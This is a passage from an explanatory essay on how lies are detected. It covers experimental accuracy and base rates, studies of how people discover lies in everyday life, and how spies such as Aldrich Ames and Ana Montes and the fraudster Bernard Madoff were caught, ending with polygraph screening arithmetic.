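| Judge answers on the spot | 235 of 500 | 3,705 of 9,500 | 6% | 60% |
| Check records | 300 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 76% | 97% |

The record check catches only 65 more lies than the manager does, but its flags are far more reliable because it seldom flags honest people. The likelihood ratio measures this reliability as how often a sign appears with lies divided by how often it appears with truths. The manager disbelieves 47% of lies and 39% of truths, so disbelief is only 1.2 times as common with lies as with truths. A flag from the record check is 60 times as common with lies as with truths.

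The odds of a lie after seeing a sign are the odds beforehand multiplied by the sign's likelihood ratio. Before anyone judges an answer, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The manager's disbelief raises them only to 1.2 to 19, so the accused employee is still about 94% likely to be honest. A flag from the record check would instead raise them to 60 to 19, making a lie about three times as likely as an honest answer.

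The comparison is somewhat unfair to the manager. In the experiments, judges had to choose between "truth" and "lie" for every message, and accusing someone had no consequences for them. A real manager would probably stay silent unless an employee seemed very suspicious. If Levine is right about transparent liars, a manager who accused only the most suspicious employees might be right more than 6% of the time, while catching fewer lies. But some honest people also seem obviously dishonest, so nervous employees would still be at risk of being wrongly accused.

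Overall accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. A company could reasonably accept many false alarms if each led only to a quick look at the invoices, but not if each led to a dismissal.

### Are the lies in experiments too trivial?

Critics such as Ekman object that too little is at stake in these experiments. Many participants lie because a researcher asks them to, and lose nothing if no one believes them, while a murderer or a fraudster has much more to fear.

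The cue research gives this objection some support. DePaulo and colleagues found that cues were stronger when people were motivated to succeed, particularly if their identity was at stake and not just money. Cues were also stronger when people lied about having done something wrong.

But stronger motivation affects honest people too. In 20 studies that varied speakers' motivation, Bond and DePaulo found that judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when speakers were motivated. Across the whole literature, judges were right about 54% of the time with motivated speakers and 53% with unmotivated ones. Motivated speakers looked less honest whether or not they were lying. On silent video, judges believed 47% of their messages, compared with 54% for unmotivated speakers, but motivation did not affect how honest people sounded. Speakers who fear being disbelieved may look more like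 people's idea of a liar.

Paying people to do well has not improved lie detection much either. In an experiment described in *Why Don't People Lie More*, students at the University of California San Diego each recorded one true and one false account of a news event. The researchers rewarded the students for being believed and online viewers for judging correctly. The viewers still did little better than chance. The students had expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos but only 51% of the false ones, so they overestimated how easily viewers would detect their lies.

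Money in a laboratory is still a modest incentive, and researchers can't ethically threaten participants with prison, but they can study real cases in which the truth came out later. In *Cry me a river* (2012), Leanne ten Brinke and Stephen Porter analyzed public appeals by people whose relatives had gone missing. Some of these speakers had murdered the missing person. The researchers examined the speakers' faces and words, and found that the liars differed in their raised eyebrows, smiles, number of words and use of tentative phrases such as "I guess". Together, these four cues separated deceptive from honest appeals with 90% accuracy.

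In *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception*, ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat that result with new cases, but only some of the cues appeared again. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, the cues as a whole predicted honesty no better than chance in the new cases. The original result would have been strong evidence for the critics if it had held up.

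Levine warned that a formula can fit one group of speakers and fail on the next, as happened here. The result removes the best reason for thinking that high stakes make lies easy to see, and it comes from one of the researchers who first reported the effect. It does not prove that high-stakes liars behave like honest people, since a few of the cues did reappear.

### Do experts do better?

In most of the experiments, college students judged whether speakers were lying. Police officers, judges and auditors hear more serious lies, so one might expect them to recognize lies better.

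Bond and DePaulo compared experts with other people in 19 studies where both groups judged the same messages. They found no reliable difference in accuracy, though non-experts scored slightly higher. Across the wider literature, experts' accuracy averaged under 55%. Experts were somewhat more skeptical, believing 52% of messages compared with 56% for other people. This fits what Meissner and Kassin found with detectives.

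A later meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, examined whether the average hid a few people with exceptional talent. The best individual score was about 75%, no higher than the best score expected if all the judges had been guessing. With thousands of participants, some will do well by luck, just as some people will toss eight heads in ten. Experienced judges again had no advantage.

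Police officers get few chances to learn from their mistakes in judging whether suspects are lying. An officer who wrongly believes a suspect may never find out, and one who wrongly disbelieves a suspect may take the suspect's nervousness as confirmation. An officer can therefore become more confident over 20 years of making these judgments without becoming more accurate.

These experiments leave out much of what experts know. A tax auditor watching a stranger on video can't examine accounts or ask questions. The experiments show that professionals have no special ability to read a stranger's behavior, but the same auditor might do much better in an interview about familiar accounts.

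Computers don't tire or get embarrassed, but they can still be poor judges of honesty. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a now outdated model, judge people's honesty in 12 studies. Its best result was 57.7%, for truths and lies about people's feelings towards their friends. Newer models may do better, particularly at judging what people say, but no observer can find a difference in behavior where none exists.

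### Can one good cue be enough?

Verschuere and colleagues accept that most cues are nearly useless, but unlike Levine, they argue that people do badly because they try to combine many weak and conflicting cues. People might do better if they used the best cue and ignored the rest. The researchers chose the amount of detail in a statement as the best cue, since liars tend to give less.

The researchers tested the idea in nine studies. In the first, 39 students read handwritten alibis. Some judged whether each writer was lying, using any cue they liked, and could not tell lies from truths. Others rated only how verifiable the details were, and gave clearly higher ratings to the truthful alibis. The researchers repeated this online with 338 people and added a group that rated only how detailed each alibi was. Both kinds of rating differed between true and false alibis by more than one standard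 deviation, while unguided judgments differed by only 0.06 standard deviations.

Those figures are average ratings and do not show how often someone would judge a single alibi correctly. To measure that, the researchers set a cut-off score using data from one online study and applied it to the other. Ratings of detail or verifiability then classified 65% to 70% of the alibis correctly, compared with 50% to 52% for unguided judgments. Testing the cut-off on new judges guards against some of the overfitting that Levine complains about, although both groups had read the same alibis. A further study used interview transcripts in German and also found an advantage for judging by detail.

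In live interviews, four interviewers spoke to 44 people, 21 of whom were lying, and rated the detail in each account from 0 to 10. Counting scores of six or more as truthful correctly classified 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies, for an overall accuracy of 79%. The choice of cue mattered, because a separate group of participants who rated how often speakers looked away could barely tell liars from truth tellers.

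These results are much better than 54%. BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* describes a survey in which 72% of experts agreed that liars provide fewer details than truth tellers. Levine calls this probably the best-documented cue, but he doubts that it can help much in judging an individual. He himself lacks visual memory, for example, so he may give few details even when he is telling the truth.

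The calculation used for the expense claims also works for the live-interview figures. If 5% of 10,000 answers are lies, the rule will catch 335 of the 500 lies and wrongly flag 855 of the 9,500 honest answers. About 28% of its flags will be right, which is much better than 6%. That could help a company decide which receipts to look at first, but more than two-thirds of the flagged answers would still be honest.

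The estimate also depends on the rule working as well elsewhere as it did with those 44 people. The advantage was smaller in the last two of the nine studies, where people who judged by detail alone were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for those who used several cues. A cut-off of six also can't suit every question, since an honest answer to "Did you pay the bill?" may contain hardly any detail.

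Liars could also learn the rule and add details. Mark could easily have told Helen that he paid at 7:15 on Monday evening, just after his shower, and that the website was slow. A listener who counts details would find this more credible than his original answer. Verschuere's results still weaken Levine's claim that no cue is worth using, but the cue that works best, detail, is also the one closest to the content of what a speaker says.

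### Behavior detection at airports

The US government tried reading behavior on a large scale. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, developed a program called Screening Passengers by Observation Techniques. Officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and sent suspicious ones for further screening. The program used 92 cues and cost US$900 million, according to Verschuere and colleagues.

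The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the TSA's program several times. In 2010, the GAO reported that the TSA had introduced it nationwide without first establishing that it was scientifically sound. Between May 2004 and August 2008, officers had sent about 152,000 passengers for further screening, and police had arrested about 1,100 of them, or 0.7%. The grounds included immigration offenses, outstanding warrants and false documents. The GAO could not establish that the program had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist.

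The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, defended the program with a 2011 study that found officers picked out high-risk passengers more often than random selection did. The GAO replied in 2013 that flaws in the study's design and data made the result inconclusive, and recommended that the TSA limit future funding. It also cited meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies, which found that people identify deception from behavior at about chance or slightly better.

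The TSA then shortened its list to 36 indicators and gave the GAO 178 sources to support them. In 2017, the GAO concluded that only three of the sources provided valid evidence and that 28 of the indicators had none.

The program is an imperfect test of lie detection. Officers were looking for people who intended harm, many of whom might never have had to lie, and nobody knows how many such people the officers missed. The arrests don't show how well officers recognized deception either, because a person with an outstanding warrant may be nervous around police without lying to anyone.

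Because attackers are so rare, even a much better method would have flagged almost only innocent passengers. Suppose one passenger in a million is planning an attack, and officers look for a sign that is 60 times as common among attackers as among other passengers, which makes it as informative as the imaginary record check. Only about one flagged passenger in 17,000 would be an attacker. With the likelihood ratio of 1.2 from the laboratory, it would be about one in 830,000.

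## How do people find out in everyday life that they were lied to?

Unlike airport officers, who have to judge a passenger within minutes, Helen had five weeks to find out about the electricity bill. She noticed nothing odd about Mark and learned of his lie from the supplier's letter. Researchers have asked people to recall a lie they were told and explain how they discovered it. Most people, like Helen, describe evidence, a third party or a confession, and very few mention only the liar's behavior. These studies support Levine's account of how people detect lies, but they leave out lies that people never discovered, and the word "discovered" in the question may prompt people to think of evidence.

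### What people remember

Hee Sun Park, Levine, McCornack and two colleagues ran the study that later researchers copied. The philosopher Peter Graham describes their method in *Deception detection research*. In 2002 the team gave 202 undergraduates at a large university in the American Midwest a questionnaire about the last time someone had lied to them. The students wrote down what the person had said, how long ago it was and how they knew the person. They also described exactly how they had discovered the lie and how long that had taken. Eight students couldn't think of a lie.

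The researchers sorted the discoveries into seven methods. In three of them, the student heard the truth from a third party, found physical evidence, or noticed a conflict with something he or she already knew. Three others were kinds of confession, in which the liar admitted the lie when asked, volunteered the truth, or let it slip by accident. In the last, the student recognized the lie from the liar's verbal or nonverbal behavior while telling it.

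Information from third parties alone accounted for 32% of the discoveries, physical evidence for 18% and confessions for 14%. Another 31% involved a combination of methods, and only 2% rested on the liar's behavior alone. Behavior played some part in about 11% of discoveries when combinations are included. Sometimes it made a student suspicious enough to look for evidence, and in other cases the student already had evidence and saw the behavior as further confirmation.

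Most of the students discovered the lie well after it was told. About 4% found out within an hour and another 21% within a day, while 59% took more than a day but less than a year. They discovered only three of the lies (1.5%) both immediately and through the liar's behavior. Coders might disagree about whether Helen's letter is physical evidence or a third party's report, but her experience otherwise resembles the students'.

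Park and colleagues warned readers not to rely on the exact percentages, because neither the students nor the lies were a random sample. Levine later built the result into his theory, so it also matters whether researchers with less stake in the theory get the same answer.

### Police officers, customs agents and other students

Masip and Herrero (2015), in *Police Detection of Deception*, put Park's questions to 22 police officers and 22 other adults in Spain. Each officer described one lie from work and one from private life. Before recalling any lie, everyone answered a general question about how lies can be detected.

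Both groups mostly named behavior when they explained how lies can be detected. But when they described a lie they had caught, they mostly named evidence, third parties and other contextual information. In a worldwide survey that Graham describes, about 64% of people said liars avert their gaze, while fewer than 1% mentioned confessions.

This contrast makes the recall studies more convincing. People often fill gaps in their memories with their general beliefs, and if these participants had done so, they would have recalled too much behavior rather than too little.

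Levine and Daiku studied customs agents in 2019 and also found that the agents detected lies mostly through information other than behavior, according to Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*. Novotny and colleagues found the same in two groups of American students in 2018.

*How People Really Suspect Lies* (Masip and Sánchez, 2019) combined Park's results with those from Spain and from Novotny's students. Behavior played a part in about 16% of the discovered lies and other information in about 84%.

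The groups differed too much for the 16% figure to describe any one of them well. In one group of Novotny's students, behavior played a part in at most 5% of the discoveries. The Spanish officers mentioned it for 38% of the lies they had caught at work and for a similar share of those in their private lives. But they also mentioned other information for 95% of the lies at work, so nearly all the officers who noticed something in the liar's behavior had other evidence too.

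### Suspecting a lie and discovering one

Novotny and colleagues thought Park's question covered only the last stage of catching a lie. Suppose Mark had blushed when Helen asked about the bill, and the blush had prompted her to telephone the supplier. If Park had asked how she found out, she would probably have mentioned the call and might have left out the blush. Novotny and colleagues compare behavior to a geological survey, which drillers use to decide where to start, although they find the oil by drilling.

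To test this, they randomly assigned 162 students to recall either a lie they had discovered or one they had suspected. The 158 students who explained how they had done so gave very different answers to the two questions:

| Basis for discovery or suspicion | Discovered lies (75 students) | Suspected lies (83 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | 37% | 19% |
| Third party | 36% | 7% |
| Confession | 15% | 1% |
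| Conflict with prior knowledge | 7% | 18% |
| Behavior | 1% | 43% |
| Combination | 4% | 11% |

The two questions also differed in that one asked about "events" and the other about "clues", a word that might have made students think of behavior. Novotny and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 142 students, in which they varied this word separately from whether the question was about suspected or discovered lies. The choice of word made no reliable difference. Behavior made up 38% of the signs that students mentioned for suspected lies and 14% of those for discovered lies.

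From these results, Novotny and colleagues concluded that people suspect lies mainly because of behavior. Masip and Sánchez reanalyzed the figures and disagreed. In the first study, behavior was the largest single category, but the other categories together were larger. Behavior figured in between 43% and 54% of the suspected lies, depending on how many of the combinations included it, while other information figured in 57%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it goes against Novotny's conclusion. In the second study, other information was further ahead.

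Masip and Sánchez still accept Novotny's more modest point, that behavior matters more for suspecting a lie than for discovering one. Levine can accept it too, since a dishonest demeanor is one of his triggers. But this point counts against a simplified version of his theory in which behavior plays no role in catching lies.

Neither study shows that suspicions based on behavior are usually right. Novotny and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many such suspicions came to nothing or led to a false accusation. They add that people who know about a lie may "remember" signs that were never there.

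Experiments on lie detection suggest that these suspicions are a poor guide to where to look. In the example of the expense claims, about 6% of the claims the manager disbelieved were lies, compared with 5% of all claims.

### Students who recalled more behavior

Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, found the opposite of the usual pattern. They set out to fix a weakness in the Spanish study of police officers, which had compared a general question about beliefs with a question about one particular lie. People might name more behavior in answer to any general question, whether or not it concerns their beliefs.

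Sánchez and Masip first asked 70 students how lies can be detected. Each student then answered one of three questions: how they had detected one particular lie, how they had detected several lies, or how they usually detect lies in everyday life.

As in the earlier study, students mentioned more contextual information when describing their experience than when describing their beliefs. Those who described a single lie named an average of 0.31 contextual signs in the first questionnaire and 1.81 in the second, while the average number of behavioral cues fell from 4.81 to 3.08. Students still named more behavioral cues than contextual signs. The difference was largest among those who described how they usually detect lies, who named an average of 4.48 behavioral cues and 0.90 contextual signs.

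Sánchez and Masip offer two explanations. About two-thirds of the students were studying criminology, and they may have been unusually thorough, listing both what had made them suspicious and what had revealed the lie. One student wrote about a friend who gave vague answers about a visit to the doctor and kept changing the subject. The student eventually asked the friend's sister, who said that doctors suspected cancer. Later, the friend admitted to the student that they had hidden it. The student's answer includes several behavioral cues, although the student learned the truth from the sister and the confession.

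Their other explanation is that the question about how students usually detect lies was too similar to the question about beliefs. The similarity may well have added to the difference across all 70 students, but it can't explain why those who described a single lie also named more behavioral cues.

The first explanation is more convincing, partly because the researchers counted each sign separately. A student who remembers that a friend blushed, hesitated and looked away has named three behavioral signs, while a student who remembers a photograph that proves the lie has named one contextual sign. The difference is much smaller when we count students instead of signs. Among those who described a single lie, 81% mentioned some behavior and 73% mentioned some contextual information.

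However, Sánchez and Masip proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they often couldn't tell from an answer which signs had raised suspicion and which had confirmed the lie. They also considered whether asking about beliefs first had made the students think of behavior, but they think this unlikely because Masip and Herrero had asked their questions in the same order and found the usual pattern. The 84% average dates from a year earlier and excludes these students, so it probably makes the recall evidence look more uniform than it is.

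### Does "discovered" simply mean "proved"?

Park's questionnaire asked students how they "found out" about the lie and when they "knew for sure". Someone who had only noticed a nervous laugh could hardly claim to have known for sure, so a lie tended to count as discovered only when something had confirmed it. Confirmation usually takes the form of evidence or a confession, and to that extent the wording of the question guaranteed that students would report those. Novotny's first study shows how much this can matter. Behavior accounted for 1% of the answers when students recalled discovering a lie and 43% when they recalled suspecting one.

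The categories also favor evidence. If Helen had seen Mark blush and questioned him until he confessed, a coder could reasonably have recorded a confession, even though she would not have asked without the blush. Levine's few transparent liars may be especially easy to miss this way, because people who can't keep a straight face often confess when challenged.

Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that accusing someone of lying can damage the accuser's own reputation, particularly if the accusation is mistaken. A listener who correctly senses a lie may therefore say nothing and never learn that the suspicion was right. They also argue that people may detect lies better unconsciously than when asked for a judgment. If so, a questionnaire would miss this ability, because participants can report only what they were aware of.

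Recall studies also contain no honest statements. Participants describe times when they believe they caught a liar, and some may have been wrong. A student who believed a false rumor about a faithful boyfriend would be counted as having discovered a lie through a third party. The studies therefore can't show how often any kind of information misleads people. The experiments on cues and demeanor do include honest speakers, so they are better evidence that behavior is an unreliable sign of lying.

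These objections weaken Park's 2% figure, but they don't make the whole result circular. The question about suspected lies did not require proof, yet students in Novotny's first study mentioned information other than behavior for 57% of them. The wording also allowed people to mention behavior alongside the proof, as many of the Spanish officers did. Contextual information therefore matters both when people begin to suspect a lie and when they confirm it. Behavior often contributes to the suspicion but seldom confirms the lie by itself.

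### Lies recorded as people caught them

When researchers ask for a single lie, people probably recall a memorable one, such as an affair revealed by a message on a phone, rather than a small excuse they saw through at once. Sánchez and colleagues reduced this problem by having students fill in an online survey whenever they felt they had detected a lie someone had told them face-to-face. Over ten weeks, 25 students reported 67 lies.

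The students detected 41 of these lies (61%) unexpectedly, suspecting nothing until they came across the information that exposed the lie, as when Helen opened the supplier's letter. Of the signs that revealed these lies, 83% were something other than behavior. Physical evidence was the most common, followed by conflicts with what the student already knew.

If most discoveries begin without any suspicion, Novotny's two-stage account, in which behavior raises a suspicion and evidence confirms it, can describe only a minority of them. Levine's theory also describes people becoming suspicious and then looking for evidence. Sánchez and colleagues add to it by suggesting that a trigger can be strong enough to expose the lie immediately.

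The students had suspected the other 26 lies before discovering them, and in these cases they did pay attention to behavior. They described 44 strategies for checking their suspicions. In 14 of these they observed or provoked behavior, in 23 they looked for other information, and the purpose of the remaining seven was unclear. For 19 of the lies, the students named one strategy as the most useful. This was looking for information other than behavior in 14 cases and a strategy concerning behavior in four.

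The delays were much shorter than in Park's study. The students detected 43% of the lies within ten minutes and 54% within an hour, compared with Park's 4% within an hour. Only 21% took two days or more. Most of the lies were not very important, averaging 2.5 out of 5, and taking part may have made the students more alert. Still, the size of the difference suggests that Park's long delays partly reflect which lies people remember. Levine's claim that lies usually come to light long afterwards is therefore less well supported than his claim that they come to light through evidence.

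Ten weeks of reports from 25 students, 19 of them women, aren't enough to settle either question. Nobody checked that the 67 lies were really lies. The students' confidence averaged 4.5 out of 5, but that is weak evidence that they were right. Graham cites a review by DePaulo and colleagues, covering 2,972 people who judged others' honesty, which found that more confident judges were no more accurate.

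### Lies that nobody discovers

People can't report lies they haven't discovered, so researchers who want to count those lies have to ask the liars. In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) had 77 college students and 70 other adults keep a diary of their conversations for a week and record every lie they told, however small. They could leave out saying "fine" when someone asked how they were.

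At the end of the week, the participants reviewed each lie and said whether the other person had discovered it. According to Graham, about 23% of the students and 15% of the other adults said yes. As far as the liars knew, more than three-quarters of the lies had gone undiscovered.

The true share could be higher or lower. Some lies may have been discovered after the week ended, as many of those in Park's study were. Other listeners may have recognized a lie but politely kept quiet, so the liar never knew. Someone who receives insincere praise for a haircut, for example, has little reason to challenge it.

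The ten-week study suggests an even lower discovery rate. Participants detected about one lie every four weeks, counting four more students who signed up but said they had noticed no lies. Every lie has at least one listener, so on average people hear roughly as many lies as they tell. If the people around these students lied about twice a day, as DePaulo's students did, each participant would have heard roughly 56 lies in four weeks and caught one, or about 2%.

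That estimate is rough, because it combines data from different countries and decades, and the Spanish students may not have filled in a survey for every trivial lie they noticed. With estimates as far apart as 2% and 23%, the real figure is still largely unknown. But both figures suggest that most everyday lies succeed, so Levine's claim that most lies come to light through evidence or confession can apply only to the lies that people discover.

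The diaries also provide little evidence about serious lies, because participants recorded few of them. Liars have more reason to hide serious lies, but the people they deceive have more reason to check, and these lies are more likely to leave traces such as missing money or an unpaid bill. The share of lies discovered may therefore be quite different for spying or fraud than for minor lies, such as false praise for a friend's haircut.

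## How are spies and fraudsters caught?

Intelligence agencies and financial regulators have far more reason to look for liars than Helen did, and they train people to do it. They still tend to catch liars the way she caught Mark, through records and other people's reports. In the cases of Aldrich Ames, Ana Montes and Bernard Madoff, investigators who questioned or tested the liar found nothing they could act on, and the truth came out years later by other means. Statistics on company fraud show a similar pattern, but they cover only discovered frauds.

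### Aldrich Ames

Ames was a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. On one day in June 1985, he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's best sources on the Soviet Union. Ten of the CIA's agents were executed, according to *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

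By the end of 1985 the CIA knew that it was losing its Soviet sources, but not why. Edward Lee Howard, a former employee, had also sold secrets, but his betrayal could account for only some of the losses. Officials wondered whether the KGB was intercepting messages or whether the sources had been careless. A presidential advisory board that reviewed the Howard case in 1986 found that the CIA's Soviet division could not "think the unthinkable", that a colleague might be a spy. This failure resembles Levine's truth-default, even though suspicion is part of an intelligence officer's job. But a CIA team began looking for the cause in October 1986, so default belief explains only the start of the delay.

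Ames took a polygraph test in May 1986. A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate during questioning, and the examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. He explained that he worked on Soviet cases, was about to move to Rome and worried that the Soviets might approach him there. The examiner repeated the questions, judged him truthful and described him as "bright" and "direct". FBI specialists who studied the charts in 1993 also saw signs of deception about disclosing secrets, but they already suspected Ames, which may have influenced their reading.

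In Rome, Ames spent so much that his colleagues talked about it, and he let them believe that his wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family. In November 1989 a colleague who knew that her family was not wealthy reported him to the CIA's Counterintelligence Center. The colleague also knew that Ames had once had little money and would have known about the lost sources. Others had heard the same story but did not know the facts that made it implausible.

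An investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house, apparently without a mortgage. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, nobody took over, and other leads occupied him for much of 1990. Unexplained wealth was also not proof of spying. The same investigator had recently investigated another officer for about a year because that officer had struggled with polygraph tests and spent far more than a CIA salary, but the money came from a spouse's inheritance.

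In 1991 the CIA finally investigated Ames's background and gave him a second polygraph test. Several colleagues described spending that his salary couldn't explain. One said they wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, and then withdrew the remark. The security officer who assessed these interviews saw no sign of espionage in them, and the polygraph examiners never received them.

Ames told the first examiner that his money came mainly from his mother-in-law. He showed no reaction when asked about financial difficulties or about working for a foreign intelligence service. He did react to a question about hiding contacts with foreigners, but four days later he passed with a different examiner. The first examiner wrote that he didn't think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

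After Ames passed, the investigators became less suspicious of him. They also relied on a poor check of his story. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, based on very limited information, that Rosario's family was prominent and financially stable. The report seemed to support his story, although it did not show that the family had ever given him money. The CIA put the inquiry on hold that fall.

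Investigators obtained Ames's bank and credit card records only in 1992. That August, they found that the dates of many of his deposits matched those of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, whom the CIA had authorized him to meet as a possible source. In September 1993, FBI agents searching his trash found a torn note about a secret meeting in Bogotá. Ames pleaded guilty the following April, nine years after he began spying.

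The CIA Inspector General concluded that the neglected financial inquiry alone delayed Ames's identification by at least two years. He was reluctant to blame the polygraph, because both examiners in 1991 said knowing about the money could have changed how they tested Ames. That is a reasonable defense of the examiners, but it also means the test depended on evidence that others had to collect first.

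### Ana Montes

Ana Montes was the senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. She spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years there, from 1985 to 2001. She passed at least one polygraph test at the agency, according to a report collected by George Maschke, a campaigner against polygraph testing, in *Source: Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Passed DIA Polygraph* (Maschke, 2001). She had reportedly learned ways to defeat the test in Cuba before she joined the DIA. She may not have needed them, since Ames passed twice with no training, and the KGB had only advised him to relax.

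Accounts differ on how Montes came under suspicion. The Washington Times (2003) reported that investigators suspected her in 1994 but couldn't prove anything, and that she kept passing secrets to Cuba until they discovered her in late 1999. In the FBI's account, a colleague with a "gut feeling" about her went to a DIA security officer in 1996. The officer interviewed her, but she admitted nothing and he took the matter no further. Four years later, he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington and told the bureau about her. FBI agents then watched her, secretly searched her apartment and recovered messages to and from Cuban intelligence on her laptop. They arrested her in September 2001, and a court later sentenced her to 25 years in prison.

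The colleague's suspicion was correct, and it eventually helped the FBI identify her. Levine's critics could fairly cite it as a case where an impression was useful. But nobody has counted how often people had similar suspicions about loyal analysts, so the case doesn't show how far to trust such impressions. The officer who interviewed her in 1996 had little to check her answers against, and so couldn't tell whether the suspicion was right.

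### Bernard Madoff

Madoff was a New York money manager who ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. He sent clients statements listing trades that had never taken place. ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says* describes a whistle-blower who repeatedly warned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that Madoff's returns were impossible. The whistle-blower, financial analyst Harry Markopolos, had worked this out from the reported results and the size of the options market, without needing to judge how Madoff looked or sounded.

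The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received six detailed and substantive complaints about Madoff, as Posner recounts in *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled*. The inspector general found no evidence that any improper connection with Madoff had influenced the staff. They had questioned Madoff in person, and when his answers were evasive or contradictory, they accepted his explanations.

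In 2006 Madoff gave SEC staff the number of his account at the clearing house, the institution that would have held his clients' shares. He later told the inspector general that he had expected the staff to call the clearing house and expose him within days. The staff never obtained the records. Investigators eventually established that his firm had made none of the trades it claimed over perhaps 13 years.

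The fraud ended in December 2008, about 16 years after the first of the six complaints, when the financial crisis led investors to ask for more money than Madoff had. He confessed to his sons, who told the authorities. His confession fits Levine's account of how lies come to light, but he confessed because he had run out of money, not because an interviewer had persuaded him to.

### How do organizations discover fraud?

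Most fraud is much smaller than Madoff's. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their employers. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
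|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| By accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |
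| Confession | 1% | 14 months |

Another 5% came to light in other ways. Tips have been the most common source in every edition since 1996. In the latest edition, employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

Third parties were also the largest single source in Park's study of students, but confessions were much more common there. One reason may be that ACFE records only how a fraud was first detected. If a bookkeeper confesses after an internal auditor shows them a false invoice, ACFE would count the case under internal audit.

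These figures support Levine's claim about third parties and records better than his claim about demeanor. ACFE has no category for frauds caught because an employee seemed dishonest. Its figures on tips show who reported a fraud, but not why. One employee may have seen a forged invoice, while another may have noticed that a colleague became nervous whenever the auditors visited.

ACFE also reports that 84% of the fraudsters showed at least one "behavioral red flag". This is limited evidence for watching people's behavior, because the term includes circumstances such as living beyond one's means, which a colleague can recognize only by knowing roughly what the person earns. The investigators also listed these signs after they knew who was guilty. Honest employees can show the same signs, as the CIA officer with the inheritance would have, and without knowing how many do, we can't calculate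 a likelihood ratio.

Organizations that monitored transactions or reconciled accounts found frauds sooner than those that learned of them from the police. ACFE sensibly takes this as a reason to search actively, but the difference may be partly due to the kinds of fraud involved. Software can quickly flag an employee who pays the same invoice twice, but it may never detect a manager who takes bribes in cash.

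Checking documents is also less reliable when the fraudster can write them. Fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of the cases and altered real ones in 33%. Ames had prepared for questions about his house with a notarized letter stating that it was a gift from his mother-in-law. An investigator who accepted the letter would still have been relying on Ames's word, while the bank's records of his deposits were much harder for him to control.

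The 2,402 cases come from investigators who chose to take part, so they are not a random sample. Among cases with a known region, 43% were in the United States or Canada.

### What do studies of American spies cover?

The US Defense Department's Personnel Security Research Center has kept a database of American spies since 1987. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) draws on the database's files on 173 people to study espionage from 1947 to 2007. The center built the database largely from public sources, so it may miss people whom an agency quietly dismissed to avoid a trial. It also can't include spies whom nobody has identified.

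Public sources may also be misleading about how agencies caught the spies they did identify. If an informant inside a foreign intelligence service names a spy, the agency has good reason to protect the informant by relying in court on bank records and searches. Counts based on public accounts could therefore understate the role of informants, though they would probably still be correct in showing that somebody other than the spy supplied the decisive information.

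The Senate's report on Ames contains two more examples. The CIA identified Howard after a KGB defector described cables about a former CIA employee with the code name "Robert". Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at US embassies, confessed to a CIA officer that he had had a relationship with the KGB. Howard was therefore identified through a third party's report and Lonetree through a confession, but two cases that happen to appear in a report about Ames are not a representative sample.

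### Can a polygraph pick out a spy?

The best-known assessment of polygraph screening is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The Council, which advised the US government on science, reviewed 57 studies of polygraph accuracy. Most were of low quality, and all tested people about specific incidents, usually a mock crime. The Council concluded that in such cases a polygraph can separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", if the people tested have not trained to beat it.

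Screening employees is harder than investigating a theft, where an examiner can ask whether someone took a particular file. In screening, the examiner has to ask broader questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed secrets to an unauthorized person, and an honest employee may wonder whether a careless remark at dinner counts. Fear of being disbelieved can also produce the same bodily responses as lying.

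The other difficulty is that spies are rare. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, of whom 10 were spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. An index of 0.90 means that if we tested one randomly chosen spy and one randomly chosen loyal employee, the spy would have the more suspicious result 90% of the time. The Council considered this better than real screening was likely to achieve. An agency can set the test to fail people readily or only when their responses are extreme:

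| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

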